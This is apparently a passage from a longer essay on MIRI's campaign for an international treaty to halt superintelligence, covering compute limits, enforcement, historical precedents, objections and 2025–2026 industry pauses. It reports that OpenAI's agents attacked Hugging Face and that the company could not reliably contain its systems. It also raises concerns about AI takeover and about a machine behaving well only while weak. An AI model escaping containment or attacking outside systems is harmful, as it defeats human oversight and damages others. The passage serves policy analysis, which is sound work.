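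### Rivalry, spreading knowledge and falling costs

Someone who fears superintelligence may still have a reason to build it. If nine companies will carry on regardless, a tenth company that stops loses its profits and makes the world hardly any safer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race this way. They apply the same reasoning to countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

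Rivalry is a good reason not to rely on one country stopping alone. But a company that builds superintelligence only because its rivals will do so anyway should welcome an agreement that stops them all. Rivalry makes superintelligence inevitable only if the rivals cannot check on one another, or if some of them want to build it even if no one else would.

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it can be to stop developing a weapon even after a rival drops out. Many physicists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb project, but the work went on. Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned this, and almost none of his colleagues followed him. By then the American government had other reasons to want the bomb, including the war with Japan.

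The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. AI developers often don't need spies, because companies publish many of their methods and some of their models. Anyone can download the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and no government could now recall every copy.

The computation needed to train a model of a given ability also falls each year, by a factor of three according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A single good idea can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation by a factor of about seven. A government that limited the size of training runs would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and might end up monitoring home computers.

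Falling costs are a more serious problem than rivalry, because they would remain a problem even if every government wanted to stop. But costs fall largely because researchers work on reducing them. States could slow the fall by restricting that research, but this would considerably reduce scientific freedom.

### Technologies that people have held back

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would allow most of the work to resume. The US government then issued rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared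 accidents did not happen.

Scientists competing for the same prizes stopped when their colleagues asked them to, but for less than a year, and before companies had much money at stake. This is good evidence that people can pause briefly to agree on precautions, but much weaker evidence that they could hold back for decades.

Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries outlawed cloning to produce a baby. Chinese scientists have since cloned monkeys, so a human clone may well be possible, yet nobody has produced credible evidence that one exists. Countries managed this without a global treaty. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration, in 2005.

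But a cloned baby would bring its makers little money and no military power, while AI companies and governments expect superintelligence to bring a great deal of both. A ban on altering babies can also survive a violation. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and most other scientists kept following the rule he had broken. If Yudkowsky is right, a ban on superintelligence could not recover in this way, because the first violation would kill everyone.

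Nuclear weapons bring power, yet states have limited their spread. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined and tested its first bomb 21 years later. Delaying superintelligence by 21 years would be extremely valuable to anyone who wants time for safety research, though it would not satisfy someone who wants to prevent it forever.

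Inspectors can look for nuclear programmes partly because enriching uranium takes large and unusual equipment. Training a leading AI model currently does too. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

The United States has relied on this bottleneck since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have still trained strong models, partly on chips that Nvidia designed to stay just within the first limits. The restrictions seem to have slowed China without stopping it. But under a treaty, China would be helping to look for the chips instead of trying to get round the restrictions.

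### How Yudkowsky's institute turned to politics

MIRI's leaders lost hope in their own research before they began to have any in governments. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the research programme it had started in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way to escape the danger from AI through hard work alone. After ChatGPT appeared, the public and legislators took that danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking his guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

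Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change of direction in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The institute's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this was very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to stop, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop quickly later. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should use that skill to help regulators write safety standards.

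The institute had not given up transhumanism. Bourgon agreed with Soares that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and that these smarter successors would work out how to build a safe machine. Vinge had also preferred to amplify human minds.

Yudkowsky had announced his new position in *Time* magazine in March 2023. More than a thousand people, including Musk, had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which no major laboratory did. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky replied that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would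 shut down the largest clusters of chips, track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. He also wanted nuclear powers to bomb rogue data centres if necessary, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. If an airstrike carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 5 per cent of everyone alive. If nothing milder would work, someone who thought the data centre had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone should order the strike, but someone who put the chance at 1 per cent should not. Governments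 would therefore have to agree on how dangerous a particular data centre was, and nobody yet knows how to measure this.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the institute's "new top priority". *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as "Shut it Down".

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and that nobody can read its goals from those numbers. This makes it harder to rule out Yudkowsky's old worry that a machine might behave well only while it is weak. A reviewer for Lawfare observes that the book spends little time on when its predictions will come true.

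MIRI was deliberately blunt because it thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and may respond to a plain warning. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts MIRI with campaigners who think a moderate tone keeps industry and government willing to listen. A warning can also attract the wrong people. Transformer's *Book Review* describes Yudkowsky's earlier accounts of what AI could do as both intoxicating and alarming, and discusses the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI.

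### How the treaty would work

MIRI was not the first to write such a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft. Yudkowsky and Soares published their version on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and Scher and colleagues published a revised one in November 2025. Both versions mainly restrict computers, because inspectors can find a warehouse full of chips more easily than they can find an idea. The main limits are the same:

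| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Anyone may do it without permission |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers must report it first, and inspectors may monitor or stop it |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Nobody may do it |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may do it |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Owners must keep it in a monitored facility |
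| Research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | States must restrict or forbid it |

Scher and colleagues propose limits on AI training that would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of GPT-4, which took OpenAI more than 10²⁵ operations. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could go on using existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for such things as medical AI and self-driving cars.

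The rule on research is the most controversial, but the limit on chips would soon be useless without it. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to be fairly safe. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, in four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under three weeks.

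States would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Officials could also interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, in an emergency or after everything else had failed, launch a limited cyber or military attack.

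The two versions differ over who makes the decisions. In the earlier one, a new International Superintelligence Agency has a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which can approve a short-notice inspection by majority vote. In the November version, the United States and China govern by consensus and may later admit others. Consensus should appeal more to the two countries whose consent matters most. But it seems to let either of them veto an inspection of its own laboratories, which is one reason the draft relies so much on each country's own intelligence agencies.

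### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign an agreement. MIRI suggests moving in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI rightly adds that governments often lack the will for a policy until a sudden crisis, but a frightened government might also decide to build superintelligence before its enemies do.

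A government could also sign and then fail to enforce the rules. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, which examines a different treaty plan, uses Chinese technology, financial and energy policy to show how this might happen. It also expresses doubt that national AI regulators would be independent of politicians. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some countries may be reckless and that the others would have to enforce a ban strictly, but they think leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on persuading leaders that superintelligence would kill everyone, because a leader who thought it would probably obey whoever built it would have a very strong reason to cheat.

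Peter Thiel fears that a global authority over AI would become a tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse the power to track researchers and computers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is a century away, people would live under surveillance for decades and gain very little safety.

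The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but well short of certain, and favours trying many measures at once. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that Yudkowsky and Soares come closer than he does to relying on a single measure. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. This follows only if milder measures would not work. If safety research and ordinary regulation could reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, a treaty imposing a halt could remove at most another two percentage points and would be much harder to justify.

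People who accept the need for a halt also disagree about when it should begin. Some would continue developing AI until it can do much of the safety research, then stop and use it for that work. In a discussion of the November draft, *New report*, sceptics reply that an AI able to do the hardest parts of the research would already be too dangerous to trust. Scher and colleagues agree, and add that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than controlling every copy afterwards.

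It is less clear how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Under the November version, either the United States or China could block any fundamental change. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but the others could use that year to make sure it lost the capacity to build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine a departing superpower cooperating with this.

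### Whether MIRI's campaign refutes Hughes

Hughes claimed that apocalyptic pessimism leads people to underestimate what they can achieve through politics. MIRI is a clear counterexample, because it became more pessimistic and then made politics its main focus.

MIRI's history fits Hughes's account of messianism much better. While Yudkowsky thought his own team might save everyone, he had little use for legislators. MIRI turned to them after it stopped believing this, and its treaty gives the institute no special role. Hughes also accepted that fear of a catastrophe can do good if it moves institutions to act, as he thought it had before the year 2000. But we can't tell from one organisation how much the change in belief mattered. Legislators also became far more willing to listen after ChatGPT, and MIRI may have turned to them simply because politics had become easier.

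In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) still reads the book as an apocalyptic story. He thinks its best chapters are the fictional ones, in which an AI called Sable kills people with engineered pandemics. He traces Yudkowsky's ideas to a fear of death and quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother died at 19. That fear may be real, but it can't explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind, because it would have to explain both why he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in 2000 and why he wants to ban it now. Watkins says he can't tell whether AI will kill us, and he does not discuss the treaty.

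### Statements, pauses and a voluntary accord

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not have to agree on a policy, which probably helped attract so many of them. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes, while the companies continued to train larger models.

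The October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence, was much more demanding. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues, but no major government has adopted the prohibition.

Companies have both weakened their promises to pause and actually paused. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone who believes the outcome is inevitable would predict this change.

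After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused the training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. It did this without any agreement that its rivals would stop too, so competition does not always force a company to carry on. But OpenAI stopped because it could not reliably contain its own systems, and it intended to resume.

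Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Coordinating the pace would matter much more, because no company could then gain much by rushing, but neither man could bring that about alone.

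In the White House accord of 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it does not limit what the companies may build. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. The auditors may still discover things that legislators need to know.

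Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence. This resembles the second stage of MIRI's plan, although the two countries have not completed the first stage or agreed to any limits.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics think that attention to extinction makes it harder to deal with the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information and racial discrimination. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

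In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be. The June participants rated all three.

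The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. All the groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

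One result did point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, the rating rose slightly instead, which could easily have been chance. The experiments give good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms.

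The results are much weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes, step by step, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version of the charge, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment need not make people ignore present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from these harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.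 Researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and enforcement over several years to find out whether this has happened.
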